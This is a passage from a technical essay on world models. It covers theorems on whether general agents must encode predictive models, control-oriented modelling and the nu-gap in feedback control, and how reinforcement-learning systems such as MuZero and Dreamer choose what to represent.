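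Some disagreement about these results is only about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

The model may also lack causal information. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer reading always change together. An agent can pursue any goal in that environment without knowing which one causes the other. But if somebody might hold the thermometer under a cold tap, the agent needs to know. Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier shown that agents able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. Coping with new environments can therefore require more knowledge than coping with new goals.

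### Average performance and hidden facts

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related theorems with weaker assumptions. The agent can choose at random, and only its *average* performance over a set of test goals matters. The tests are again bets between two outcomes. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + *m*, and the agent picks the worse side with probability *w*, its success rate falls short of the best possible one by a fraction

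*w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

On a bet with odds of 75 to 25, an agent that wins 10 percent less often than it could must be picking the worse side 15 percent of the time. On a bet with odds of 51 to 49, it could pick the worse side every time and win only about 4 percent less often. Good average performance is therefore evidence that the agent can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but only when their probabilities are far apart.

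When the agent can see the full state, Nayebi's bound on the average error in the recovered probabilities can take the form 1.7/√*n* + 1.5*δ*, plus a smaller term that shrinks as 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts in each test and *δ* is the average shortfall. With 10,000 attempts and a shortfall of 2 percent, the two main terms add up to about 4.7 percentage points. Longer tests reduce the first term but not the second, so assuming a larger shortfall weakens the guarantee however long the tests are.

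Nayebi also covers agents that can't see everything. Suppose two living rooms are both at 20 degrees, but someone has just opened a window in one of them. The chance that the temperature will fall below 18 within an hour is 75 percent in that room and 25 percent in the other. An agent that remembers the window can bet correctly 75 percent of the time in both rooms. An agent that has forgotten it must treat the rooms alike, so it is right 50 percent of the time on average. Nayebi proves that an agent with a small enough shortfall must remember such differences if those differences come up often enough in the tests.

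An agent could win as many even-odds bets as possible by knowing only which outcomes are more likely than not, so these bets can't reveal everything it would need for forecasting. To recover the actual probabilities, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers the event to a 65 percent lottery but not to a 75 percent one, it treats the event's probability as between 65 and 75 percent. As in the example of the caretaker's note, a wider range of thresholds requires more precise information.

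Nayebi emphasises that these conclusions depend on the tests, because no theorem can show that an agent must register a difference that its goals never test. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests and store only the distinctions that the tests require, their memories must match, apart from relabelling. As on the middle view, the agents must draw the same distinctions but may store them differently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the idea to agents that observe only part of their environment.

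It is still unclear how precisely a model could be recovered from an agent's choices about everyday goals. A sceptic could object that all these tests already ask for forecasts. A robot that has to choose between "at most 7 ignitions" and "more than 7" must judge the boiler's reliability, so it is not surprising that its choice reveals a forecast, and a household robot might never receive such a goal. But ordinary goals can involve similar choices. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or look for an engineer, where the best choice depends on how likely each plan is to succeed. Their proof also needs only a small selection of the possible goals, and they expect that other selections would work too.

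### Beliefs in the eye of an observer

Virgo and colleagues redefined what it means to have a model, which let them prove a theorem that applies to every successful regulator, including those with a single goal. In their theory, an observer chooses which combined states of the regulator and its environment count as good. The regulator succeeds if there is a set of good combined states that the system, once inside, never leaves. For each state of the regulator, the observer can list the environment states paired with it in that set and treat the list as the regulator's belief about the environment.

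Suppose a room warms by a degree a minute with the furnace on and cools by a degree a minute with it off. The good temperatures are 18 to 22 degrees. At the end of each minute, the thermostat turns the furnace on if the room is below 20 and off otherwise. One suitable set pairs "on" with 18 and 19 degrees and "off" with 20, 21 and 22. An observer can therefore interpret the thermostat as believing, whenever the furnace is on, that the room is at 18 or 19.

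After another minute of heating, the room must be at 19 or 20. If the sensor registers "below 20", the room must be at 19. The furnace stays on, so the thermostat still "believes" that the room is at 18 or 19, which is true but less precise than it could be. Under the theory, a regulator can forget information in this way, but it cannot rule out a state that is consistent with its evidence.

The same thermostat has different beliefs if the observer chooses a different set. Once it has settled, it alternates between "on" at 19 degrees and "off" at 20. If the set contains only these two combinations, the thermostat believes that the room is at exactly 19 degrees whenever the furnace is on. Nothing inside the thermostat makes either interpretation the correct one.

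Virgo and colleagues prove that a regulator succeeds if and only if an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that its goal is satisfied. The theorem covers deterministic systems that change in steps, including those in which the regulator observes only part of its environment. It applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so can be interpreted as having one unchanging belief, such as that the door is open. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem showed that designers should always begin with a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not conclude this from theirs.

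This theorem gives little reason to expect a controller and a forecaster to share a model, because most of the detail can come from the observer's description of the environment rather than the regulator. In the example, the observer's model has five temperatures, but the thermostat has only two states. A forecaster who saw only those two states could not reliably predict even the next minute's temperature.

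### Widening the range of goals

The wider a controller's range of goals, the more of a forecaster's information it needs. For a heating system that only keeps one room near 20 degrees, a yes-or-no reading of whether the room is below 20 is enough. If the owner wants the room at exactly 20 in any steady weather, a running total of past errors is enough. If the owner can ask for any temperature at any hour, the system needs information about how quickly the room warms and cools, which a forecaster also needs. If it must carry out long plans with alternatives in case the boiler fails, it needs a rough estimate of how often the boiler fails.

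But even a system with many goals needs only the information relevant to them. If all its goals concern the living room, and the attic doesn't affect the living room, it doesn't need to predict the attic's temperature. A forecaster who wants to predict that temperature would need a different model.

Researchers could test whether everyday goals require as much information as the bets in the proofs. They could train agents on ordinary tasks, extract transition probabilities from the agents' choices, and compare these with the probabilities from networks trained to forecast the same environment.

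Finding out whether an agent *uses* the model it encodes is harder. Researchers can change an internal state that seems to represent some fact and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this can be circular, because expecting the agent to act competently after the change comes close to assuming that it has a causal model, which is what the experiment is meant to establish.

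## Is the best forecasting model also the best model for control?

A controller with many goals needs information about how its system changes, but any model that provides this information has errors. The best model for forecasting is often not the best one for designing a controller, because the errors that harm forecasts are not always the ones that harm control, as a textbook example shows.

### Three models, alone and under feedback

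*Robust Performance*, a chapter of Karl Åström and Richard Murray's 2008 textbook *Feedback Systems*, compares pairs of models. A software tutorial, JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, puts three of them side by side:

P1 = 100/(*s* + 1)

P2 = 100/((*s* + 1)(0.025*s* + 1)²)

P3 = 100/(*s* − 1)

These are transfer functions, a shorthand for differential equations in which *s* stands for "the rate of change of". In P1, the output *y* responds to the input *u* like this:

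d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 100*u*

If we write *sy* for d*y*/d*t* and solve for *y*, we get *y* = 100*u*/(*s* + 1). P3 has +*y* where P1 has −*y*, so its output grows faster as it gets larger. P2 is P1 with two short lags added, perhaps from a slow valve and a slow sensor. The output of each lag covers about 63% of the distance to a new value in 0.025 seconds.

Suppose the input stays at 1 and each model runs alone. P1's output climbs towards 100, and P2's follows just behind, never more than about 4.5 away. P3's output passes 600 within two seconds and keeps rising. JuliaControl adds noise to P1's output and points out that it would be very hard to tell from such data whether P1 or P2 fits better. A forecaster could use P2 in place of P1, but not P3.

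Unit feedback sets the input to the target minus the output, *u* = *r* − *y*. P1 then becomes

d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 100(*r* − *y*) = −101*y* + 100*r*

which is 100/(*s* + 101) as a transfer function. The same step turns P3 into 100/(*s* + 99). With a target of 1, P1 settles at 0.99 and P3 at 1.01, both within a few hundredths of a second. The feedback is so strong that it hardly matters whether the system, left alone, would have settled or run away.

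P2 becomes unstable because of the two lags. Its output swings about seven times a second, and the swings double in size roughly every half second. At about 6.5 cycles per second, P2's output runs half a cycle behind its input, so a correction meant to oppose the swing reinforces it. A wave at this frequency also grows by a factor of 1.19 on each trip around the loop.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
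| Output after 1 second, alone | 63 | 61 | 172 |
| Output after 5 seconds, alone | 99 | 99 | 14,741 |
| Unit feedback, target 1 | Settles at 0.99 | Unstable | Settles at 1.01 |
| Feedback with gain 0.2, target 1 | Settles at 0.95 | Settles at 0.95 | Settles at 1.05 |

The last row uses a gentler controller, which multiplies the shortfall by 0.2 before applying it. A wave of 6.5 cycles per second now returns at 0.24 times its former size and dies away, so P2 is stable. Any gain below about 0.84 would keep P2 stable, since 0.84 × 1.19 is 1. But the steady error rises from 1% to 5%.

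Lowering the gain much further, to 0.005, reverses the original result. P1 and P2 settle at the same value, while P3 diverges because the feedback is too weak to stabilize it. So the controller, as well as the system, determines whether the serious error is in the lags or in the sign of *y*.

### A distance made for feedback

A common way to measure the distance between two models is to feed both the same sine wave of amplitude 1 and find the largest difference between their outputs at any frequency. JuliaControl calculates a distance of 4.84 between P1 and P2. The distance between P1 and P3 is infinite because P3 is unstable. These distances match how the models behave on their own, but Frank (2018) warns in *Control Theory Tutorial* that models that behave alike on their own can behave differently in a feedback loop, and vice versa.

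The ν-gap (nu-gap), which Glenn Vinnicombe developed, compares models for use in feedback. It runs from 0 to 1. For two models P and Q, it is usually the largest value, over all frequencies, of

|P − Q| / √((1 + |P|²)(1 + |Q|²))

where |P| is the size of P's output for a wave of size 1. The bottom of the fraction discounts differences at frequencies where both outputs are large, since strong feedback can correct those. For very slow waves, P1 multiplies the input by 100 and P3 multiplies it by −100. The difference of 200, divided by 10,001, gives a ν-gap of 0.02. P1 and P2 differ most on this measure at about ten cycles per second, where P1's output is 1.5 times its input and P2's is only 0.4 times. That gives 0.89. The textbook prints 0.98, but *Control Theory Tutorial* and JuliaControl both calculate 0.89, and Frank could not find the reason for the discrepancy.

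The definition also includes a condition that detects differences between models that the fraction alone would miss. If the 100 in P1 and P3 were 0.5, unit feedback would no longer stabilize P3, and the condition would set the ν-gap between the two models to 1.

A controller has a stability margin on a given model, also between 0 and 1, and is guaranteed to stabilise every system whose ν-gap from that model is smaller than the margin. Unit feedback has a margin of about 0.71 on P1, so it must also stabilise P3. As Frank explains, the margin can shrink by no more than the ν-gap, so on P3 it is at least 0.69. P2 is too far from P1 for any guarantee. With the gain of 0.005, the margin on P1 is only 0.015, which is less than the ν-gap to P3, so the guarantee does not cover P3, and the controller fails to stabilise it.

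The guarantee's condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A gain of 0.2 has a margin of 0.21 on P1, far below 0.89, but it still stabilises P2. An engineer can therefore use the ν-gap to identify safe substitute models, but a large gap doesn't prove that a given controller will fail.

### Fitting a model to its use

System identification means building a model from measurements of a system's inputs and outputs. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, describes how engineers' aims changed. From 1965 to the late 1980s, they usually fitted the best model they could and then designed a controller as if the model were the true system. Meanwhile, researchers had come to see identification as finding the best approximation within a chosen set of models. If a model is only an approximation, it makes sense to ask what it is for. Around 1990, researchers began to treat fitting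 the model and designing the controller as one problem, and by one estimate they published about 1,500 papers on it over the next 12 years.

Gevers distinguishes two kinds of model error. Variance error comes from noise and limited data, so it shrinks as measurements accumulate. Bias error comes from using a kind of model that is too simple to match the system, so more data does not remove it. But an engineer can influence where the bias falls, for instance by making the model accurate for fast changes and poor for slow ones.

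Gevers gives a simple example of a bad model that is good for control. The true system is 1/(*s* + 1) and the model is 1/*s*. If the system were a heated room, the model would leave out all heat loss, so it would forecast that the temperature rises forever while the heater is on. But with a feedback gain of 100, the true system becomes 100/(*s* + 101) and the model becomes 100/(*s* + 100), which are almost the same.

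A controller designed from a simple model can work well if the model is accurate where accuracy matters for control. The Åström and Murray chapter calculates how much model error a cruise control can tolerate. At the most sensitive frequency, about one cycle every 18 seconds, the car's response can differ from the model's by up to 87% of the latter without making the feedback loop unstable. For changes that occur nearly once a second, the difference can be five times the model's response, so the designer can ignore the transmission's fast behaviour. Machines with many strong resonances are an exception, because they may also respond strongly at high frequencies.

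Data gathered while a controller is running help make a model accurate about the behaviour that matters for control. If an engineer adds a random test signal to the target in the loop around P1, feedback cancels most of the signal's slow changes. These reach the system's input at 1/101 of their original size, while changes of ten cycles per second arrive at about half size. A simple model fitted to these data will mostly fit the faster behaviour, where P1 and P2 differ. If the same signal went straight into the system with the loop open, the slow changes would dominate the output and the fit.

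A model is good for control if it behaves like the real system under the controller designed from it, but engineers can't design that controller until they have the model. They therefore fit a model using data collected under the current controller, use it to design a better controller, collect new data with that controller running, and fit the model again. Gevers warns that this process may not converge or end with a stable system, so each change should be cautious. Industry nevertheless adopted it quickly, partly because plant engineers had never liked switching off their controllers to run experiments.

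### A reactor model cut from 42 to 7

*Control Oriented Low Order Modelling of a Complex PWR Plant* (Bendotti, Codrons and colleagues, 1998) compared several ways to derive a simple model of a nuclear power plant. The researchers started from a simulator at the French electricity company EDF. They described its behaviour near 95% of maximum power with a model of order 42, which tracks 42 changing quantities, and treated this model as the real plant. They wanted to replace two simple controllers, one for electrical power and one for the water level in the condenser, with a single controller for both.

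They obtained models of order 7 in three ways. The first simplified the large model without taking the existing controllers into account. The second simplified it so that its behaviour under those controllers changed as little as possible. The third fitted 19 numbers to 10,000 measurements taken with those controllers running, without using the large model's equations. The researchers then applied the same design procedure to every model, and each resulting controller had an order five higher than its model's.

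| How they made the model | Model order | Controller order | Result on the simulated plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplified without the controllers | 7 | 12 | Unstable |
| Simplified without the controllers | 12 | 17 | Similar to the successful order-12 controllers |
| Simplified to match behaviour under feedback | 7 | 12 | Much better than the existing controllers |
| Simplified to match behaviour under feedback | 4 | 9 | Still reasonable |
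| Fitted to data gathered under feedback | 7 | 12 | Much better than the existing controllers |

Taking account of feedback let the researchers use far smaller models. This mattered more than whether they simplified a large model or fitted a small one directly, though direct fitting didn't require an accurate large model.

This only approximates a comparison between a forecaster's model and a controller's. The plant's unstable behaviour rules out the most common way of simplifying a model, so even when Bendotti and colleagues left out the controllers, they used a method whose error sets an upper limit on a distance closely related to the ν-gap. That method still failed at order 7, which suggests that the simplification has to reflect the particular control task, not just feedback in general. The evidence comes from one simulated plant near one power level.

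### Drones, traffic lights and learned models

Engineers still find the same conflict when they fit models with modern machine-learning methods. In *Smart Predict-Then-Control*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) simulated a four-rotor drone following a curved path in gusty wind. They started with a model fitted to predict the drone's next state, then adjusted it according to the control actions it would lead to. An updated version of their method also recalculates part of the measure that guides these adjustments as it runs. They also tried adding a control-cost penalty to the usual fit, and adjusting the model and controller together to reduce tracking error.

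| Method | Mean squared prediction error | Typical distance from the path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted only to predict | 0.0015 | 20 cm |
| Prediction plus a control penalty | 0.0021 | 38 cm |
| Model and controller adjusted together | 0.0028 | 8 cm |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.0024 | 7 cm |
| Li and colleagues' method, updated | 0.0026 | 6 cm |

The best predictor was far from the best at following the path. But the control penalty made both prediction and path-following worse, so losing accuracy doesn't by itself improve control. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because Li and colleagues gave their own method a preview of the estimated wind that the prediction-only method lacked, and the joint method changed the controller too.

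A short theorem in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) helps explain such results. It concerns a planner that predicts the cost of each possible plan and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. If no prediction is wrong by more than *g*, the true cost of the chosen plan is at most 2*g* above that of the best plan. The bound is 2*g* because the planner may underestimate the cost of the chosen plan by up to *g* and overestimate the cost of the best plan by up to *g*.

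A model's average error does not determine how good the chosen plan is. Suppose a model underestimates the cost of all 100 plans by 5. Its average error is 5, but the planner still picks the lowest-cost plan. Another model is exactly right about 99 plans, which cost 10 or more, but predicts that a plan costing 50 will cost nothing. Its average error is only 0.5, yet the planner picks that plan. Planning makes this kind of error especially harmful, because a search for the lowest-cost plan tends to find plans whose costs the model wrongly predicts to be low.

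Better forecasts can also fail to improve control because the improvement comes where no decision depends on it. In *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026), the controller had a useful choice of which traffic to let through at only two junctions. A 4% improvement in average accuracy would not help if it came at the other junctions. The paper recommends first checking whether even a perfect forecast would improve the signals.

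Still, better prediction often improves control. *$\varepsilon$-WM* (2026) compared 11 learned models, all with the same planner, on a simulated control task in which a joint fails. More accurate models tended to earn higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.75, and the most accurate model scored highest. This fits the theorem if the models that were more accurate overall were also more accurate about the plans the planner was likely to choose.

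Some constraints on a model can help with both forecasting and control. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to give learned models properties that control designers rely on, such as never releasing more energy than the system has received. An engineer can build the property into the equations, penalise models that lack it, or reject them. The model may then fit its training data slightly less well, but if the real system has the property, the model will probably forecast new situations better. Other researchers tailor models to their use much more closely and train them only to predict an agent's reward.

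### Where an approximate model can afford to be wrong

Gevers notes that an exact model is optimal for every application. If P2 is the real system, anyone who knows its three parameters (100, 1 and 0.025) can both forecast its output and calculate that the feedback gain must stay below 0.84.

Suppose there is room for only two numbers. A forecaster should keep roughly 100 and 1, which gives P1. But P1 is stable at any positive gain, so a designer who relied on it might choose a gain of 1 and make the real system unstable.

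A control designer would do better to keep the speed at which the output first rises, 100 per second, and the combined delay of the two lags, about 0.05 seconds. The output of a model built from these two numbers starts rising after 0.05 seconds and never levels off. Five seconds after the input is switched on, its forecast is 495, while the real output is 99. But the model also gives an upper limit of about 0.31 for the gain, which is stricter than necessary but correctly rules out a gain of 1 and allows 0.2.

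With only two numbers per model, the forecaster and the designer need different models, just as they needed different bits when a device could store only one. A third number lets one model serve both. The two-number models are both short differential equations describing the same system, so they need not differ in form or direction of fit. They differ in aspect, because one keeps the level at which the output settles and the other keeps the delay. Their predictions for what happens after five seconds also conflict, but the designer can tolerate the false one because feedback will have corrected the output long before then.

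Three numbers are enough for P2 only because P2 is a textbook example. Even the reactor's order-42 model approximated a more complicated simulator and was valid near one power level. Any model of a real plant has some error, and a forecaster and a control designer will often want that error in different places.

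## How much each purpose lets a learning agent ignore

Like an engineer whose model has room for only two numbers, a learning agent must decide what to leave out, but it has far more to choose from, such as every pixel on a screen. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, researchers can work out exactly what each purpose lets an agent ignore.

At every step, the agent is in a *state* and takes an *action*, which affects the next state. It also receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it is doing. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy, or rule for choosing actions. Later rewards count for less in this total. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 percent of its size, and a reward two steps away for 81 percent.

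### A door and a light

Suppose a room has a door, which is open or closed, and a light that switches on or off at every step. The agent can push or wait. Pushing makes the door open at the next step and waiting makes it closed, whatever its current position. At each step the agent gets a reward of 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed.

Pushing is always the best action. If the door is open and the agent keeps pushing, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If the door is closed, the agent misses the first reward, so the value is 9.

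| Job | Door now | Light now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast later observations, given the actions | Ignores it | Needs it |
| Value the present state | Needs it | Ignores it |
| Choose the best action | Ignores it | Ignores it |

The forecaster can ignore the door's current position because the next action alone determines where the door will be. It needs to know whether the light is on now, because that determines whether the light will be on at every later step. A two-bit record of both facts serves all three jobs. With only one bit, forecasting and valuing would need different records.

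*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) defines exactly what a forecaster needs. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations after taking those actions. A system's state is a set of predictions from which all other predictions can be calculated. In the room, the probability of seeing the light on after one push is enough. It is 1 if the light is off now and 0 if it is on, and it determines what the agent would see after any series of pushes and waits. Two histories that end with the same light but different doors give the same prediction for every test, so they count as the same state.

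Describing a system's state with predictions can also be more compact than the usual method of listing the hidden conditions it might be in. Singh and colleagues describe a system that no finite list of hidden conditions can model, but whose state can be described with only three predictions.

### Which states an agent can merge

An agent that ignores the light treats "open with the light on" and "open with the light off" as one state. Researchers call this state abstraction. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman arranged the main kinds in a hierarchy, which they summarise in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Each level in the table lets an agent merge at least as many states as the level above.

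| What two states must share before the agent merges them | What else this lets the agent ignore | Does planning with the merged states find the best policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards, and the chances of moving to each merged state | Features that never affect reward | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Different routes to the same values | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards | Values under worse policies | Yes |
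| The best action and its value | How bad the other actions are | Yes |
| The best action | How good the best action is | Not always |

In the room, the first four levels all keep the door and drop the light, provided that "every policy" means every policy that also ignores the light. Even the most detailed level models only the parts of the room that affect reward, so it discards the one fact the forecaster needs.

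The last level merges all four states into one, because pushing is best in each of them. But an agent that planned with this merged state could not work out that it should push. If the door is open half the time, the merged state has an average reward of 0.5 and both actions lead back to it, so the planner would give pushing and waiting the same value, 5. An agent can ignore everything once it has the rule "always push", but it may need to track the door while it is still looking for that rule. It could also find the rule by trying "always push" and "always wait" for a while and comparing the rewards, and Walsh and colleagues note that such methods may still work at the last level.

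Learning by trial and error is slightly more demanding than planning. Walsh and colleagues consider Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Q-learning finds the right values and the best policy at the first three levels. At the fourth, the estimates may never settle if the agent keeps changing how it behaves, although the action with the highest estimate is still the best one.

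In their example, an agent has to cross a grid that also contains a colour and a counter, each with *d* possible settings. The agent can change either one, but neither helps it reach the goal. The penalty for changing the colour is larger at higher colour settings, while the penalty for changing the counter is always the same. If *d* is 10, a full record distinguishes 100 situations at every position on the grid. An agent that needs the value of every action can ignore the counter but not the colour, which leaves 10 situations per position. An agent that needs only the best action and its value can ignore both, because the best action never changes the colour.

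All five levels require states to match exactly on something. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact matching doesn't help when no two situations are exactly alike. They study agents that merge similar states with a limited loss of reward.

### Models that only have to get values right

So far the agent has known how the room works, but usually an agent has to learn a model, and then its purpose can affect the model as well as the state. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that is right about value, even if it is wrong about other things.

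Their definition uses a calculation that most planning methods repeat many times, the Bellman update. It takes a function *v* that assigns a number to each state, and a policy, and computes for each state

reward now + 0.9 × (average of *v* over the possible next states)

where 0.9 is the discount. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they always give the same result. For example, suppose a model of the room treats the light as never changing. Its forecast of the next light is wrong every time. But if *v* is 10 for an open door and 9 for a closed one, the false model and the true one agree on every update. A planner that cares only about the door can use either.

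The planner's requirements become stricter with more functions. A full model of the room has a row of four probabilities for each of the eight combinations of state and action. Each row adds up to 1, so the model has 24 free numbers. Getting the door right fixes 16 and leaves 8, one in each row for the light. If somebody also wants the light on, *v* has to depend on the light, and the false model fails. Grimm and colleagues prove that with enough different policies and functions, only the true model is left. In the room, the two policies "always push" and "always wait" and four independent functions are enough.

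According to *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), training an agent on sufficiently diverse rewards implicitly encodes the environment's transition probabilities in its action values, even if the agent learns no explicit model. This fits the earlier theorems about agents with many goals.

Grimm and colleagues also ran experiments in three small environments. They collected data by acting at random, fitted one model to predict the next state and another to be value equivalent, and used each to learn a policy. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the researchers restricted what the models could store. We would expect this pattern if the two purposes conflict because of limited capacity.

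Conversely, it is easy to produce a model that forecasts well but controls badly. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They started with a model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, which contains about 1 percent of its parameters. They searched for small changes that would lower the reward without making the forecasts worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's likelihood, a measure of how much probability it gives to what actually happens, rose slightly.

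Lambert and colleagues were looking for a bad model, so this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. They also compared 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 of a simulated runner. Better forecasts tended to go with higher rewards when the models were tested on data from expert behaviour, but they found no clear trend on data covering the whole range of states.

One remedy for this mismatch is to train the model with more weight on states near the path a good controller would take. This helped with the cart when data were scarce. But models trained too close to the ideal path did worse, because the real controller sometimes strayed from it and the model had little information about how to get back. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds that the mismatch is often tolerable when an agent has a single task, but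 becomes critical when the environment changes.

### MuZero and Dreamer

Two well-known systems from what is now Google DeepMind train their models to predict different things. MuZero (2019) turns an observation into an internal state, predicts how that state will change after each possible action, and searches through sequences of actions to find a good one. Its training compares its predictions of reward, value and policy with what happened or with the results of its own search. Nothing requires the internal state to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. In the room example, the state would not need to include the light. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that this training was enough for superhuman performance in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games.

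Dreamer also predicts rewards, but it has a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the observation from the internal state. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that all the information about the observation then has to pass through that state. In the room, Dreamer would have to represent the light. Another difference is that Dreamer learns a policy by practising inside its model and does not search when it acts.

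In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tested the third version, DreamerV3, on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It scored higher than MuZero on Atari games using a fraction of the computation, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human data or a hand-designed series of easier tasks.

The two systems differ in too many ways for their scores to show which training signal matters. Hafner and colleagues tested this more directly on 14 tasks by preventing one signal at a time from shaping Dreamer's internal states. They found that performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting reward and value. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports results from an earlier test of DreamerV2 on 55 games.

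| Signal removed | Games where DreamerV2 did worse | Games where it did better | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image reconstruction | 51 | 3 | 1 |
| Reward prediction | 22 | 15 | 18 |

The tests concern how an agent *learns* a representation, so they don't show that a good controller has to represent everything it sees. A training signal can be useful even if it makes the agent represent some things it doesn't need. Suppose an agent in the room has so far only waited and has never received a reward. Learning to predict reward won't make it represent the door, but learning to reconstruct what it sees will. Once the agent has found out that open doors lead to reward, it can safely ignore the light, although training it on reconstruction will still make it keep track of the light.

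Results from 2026 support this reading by showing that an agent can sometimes learn without reconstruction if it has another rich signal. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) removes the decoder and trains the model to predict its own future internal representations. On Crafter, a simple survival game, it performs as well as the version of Dreamer that reconstructs images.

By contrast, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that robot policies trained inside a learned model improved less when the model had no decoder. It tested them on a set of long simulated manipulation tasks. Removing the decoder from LeWorldModel, another 2026 system, had improved planning. The robotics paper suggests that both results could be right, because a planner benefits from a compact state without visual detail, while an agent learning which action to take and how much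 each situation is worth may benefit from more information about objects.

If so, two methods of *control* can favour different representations, and knowing whether a system is built for prediction or control isn't enough to predict what it will represent. This is tentative, since the two results come from different systems and tasks. A better test would take one model, with and without a decoder, and use each version for both planning and policy learning.

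### MuZero's model under unfamiliar policies

MuZero's success might suggest that its model is accurate about value, if not about pixels. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the agent would actually get.

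The predictions were almost perfect for the next few steps, but the errors grew over longer sequences, even for the agent's own policy. The errors also grew as the actions became less like those the agent would normally choose. On the first two tasks, models from early in training were poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This is a problem for planning, which is meant to find policies better than the current one.

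MuZero normally begins its search with actions to which its policy network gives high probability. To make success depend on the model, He and colleagues removed this guidance and stopped the search from using MuZero's separate value network. The search still worked to some extent on the cart task, though much less well than with a perfect model, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. The policy network's guidance seems to matter partly because it keeps the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well.

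MuZero's model is therefore narrower than value equivalence ideally allows. It is meant to predict value accurately under many policies, but it does so mainly for those that produced its training data. He et al. suspect that other training signals, such as reconstruction, might help models generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this. They studied only small versions of one algorithm, so their results don't show that every model trained on value has the same weakness.

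### Storing answers to one kind of question

An agent can also save work by storing the same information in another form. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, from a representation that stores the answers to certain questions in advance. Its main example of such a representation is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993.

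For a fixed policy, let *P* be the table of chances of moving from each state to each other state, and let *γ* be the discount. The successor representation is the table

*M* = (*I* − *γP*)⁻¹ = *I* + *γP* + *γ*²*P*² + …

where *I* stands for the agent's present state, *γP* for the next one, and so on. Each entry is the number of times the agent will be in a given state, with later visits counting for less. (Carvalho and colleagues start counting from the next step, which leaves out the *I*.) If *r* lists the reward in each state, the values are

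*V* = *Mr*

Suppose the agent in the room always pushes. Starting from an open door, it will make 10 discounted visits to "open" and none to "closed". Starting from a closed door, it will make 9 discounted visits to "open" and 1 to "closed". Multiplying these visits by the rewards, 1 for "open" and 0 for "closed", gives values of 10 and 9, as before. If the reward for an open door rises to 3, the agent can calculate the new values, 30 and 27, without further experience or planning.

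But these are the values of keeping the same policy. If the reward moves to the closed door, *M* gives values of 0 and 1, which are correct for an agent that keeps pushing. The agent should now wait, which would earn 9 from an open door and 10 from a closed one. The table doesn't contain these values because it was built for a policy that never waits.

*M* also makes some forecasts harder. If the light is on now, the agent will make about 5.26 discounted visits to "on" and 4.74 to "off". The agent needs only these totals to value a reward for being in the light, but it can't read directly from them whether the light will be on in seven steps' time. With a model, it can work that out by running seven steps forward. Anyone who knows the discount can recover *P* from *M* by inverting the table, so for a fixed policy the two forms contain the same information but differ in how much computation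 a given question takes.

Stored answers are also harder to correct when the environment changes. If somebody jams the door shut, an agent with a model can correct its prediction of what follows a push and plan again, but an agent with *M* has to correct every entry that depended on pushes working. Carvalho and colleagues therefore place the successor representation between a full model and a plain list of values. Unlike a list of values, it copes well with new rewards, but it handles changes in how the world works less well than a model does.

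### States defined by goals

In most reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the states first and then specifies how rewarding they are. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's goals determine what its states are. Someone crossing a road needs to distinguish a red pedestrian signal from a green one, while someone hailing a taxi needs to distinguish free taxis from occupied ones. Amir and colleagues trace the idea to the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

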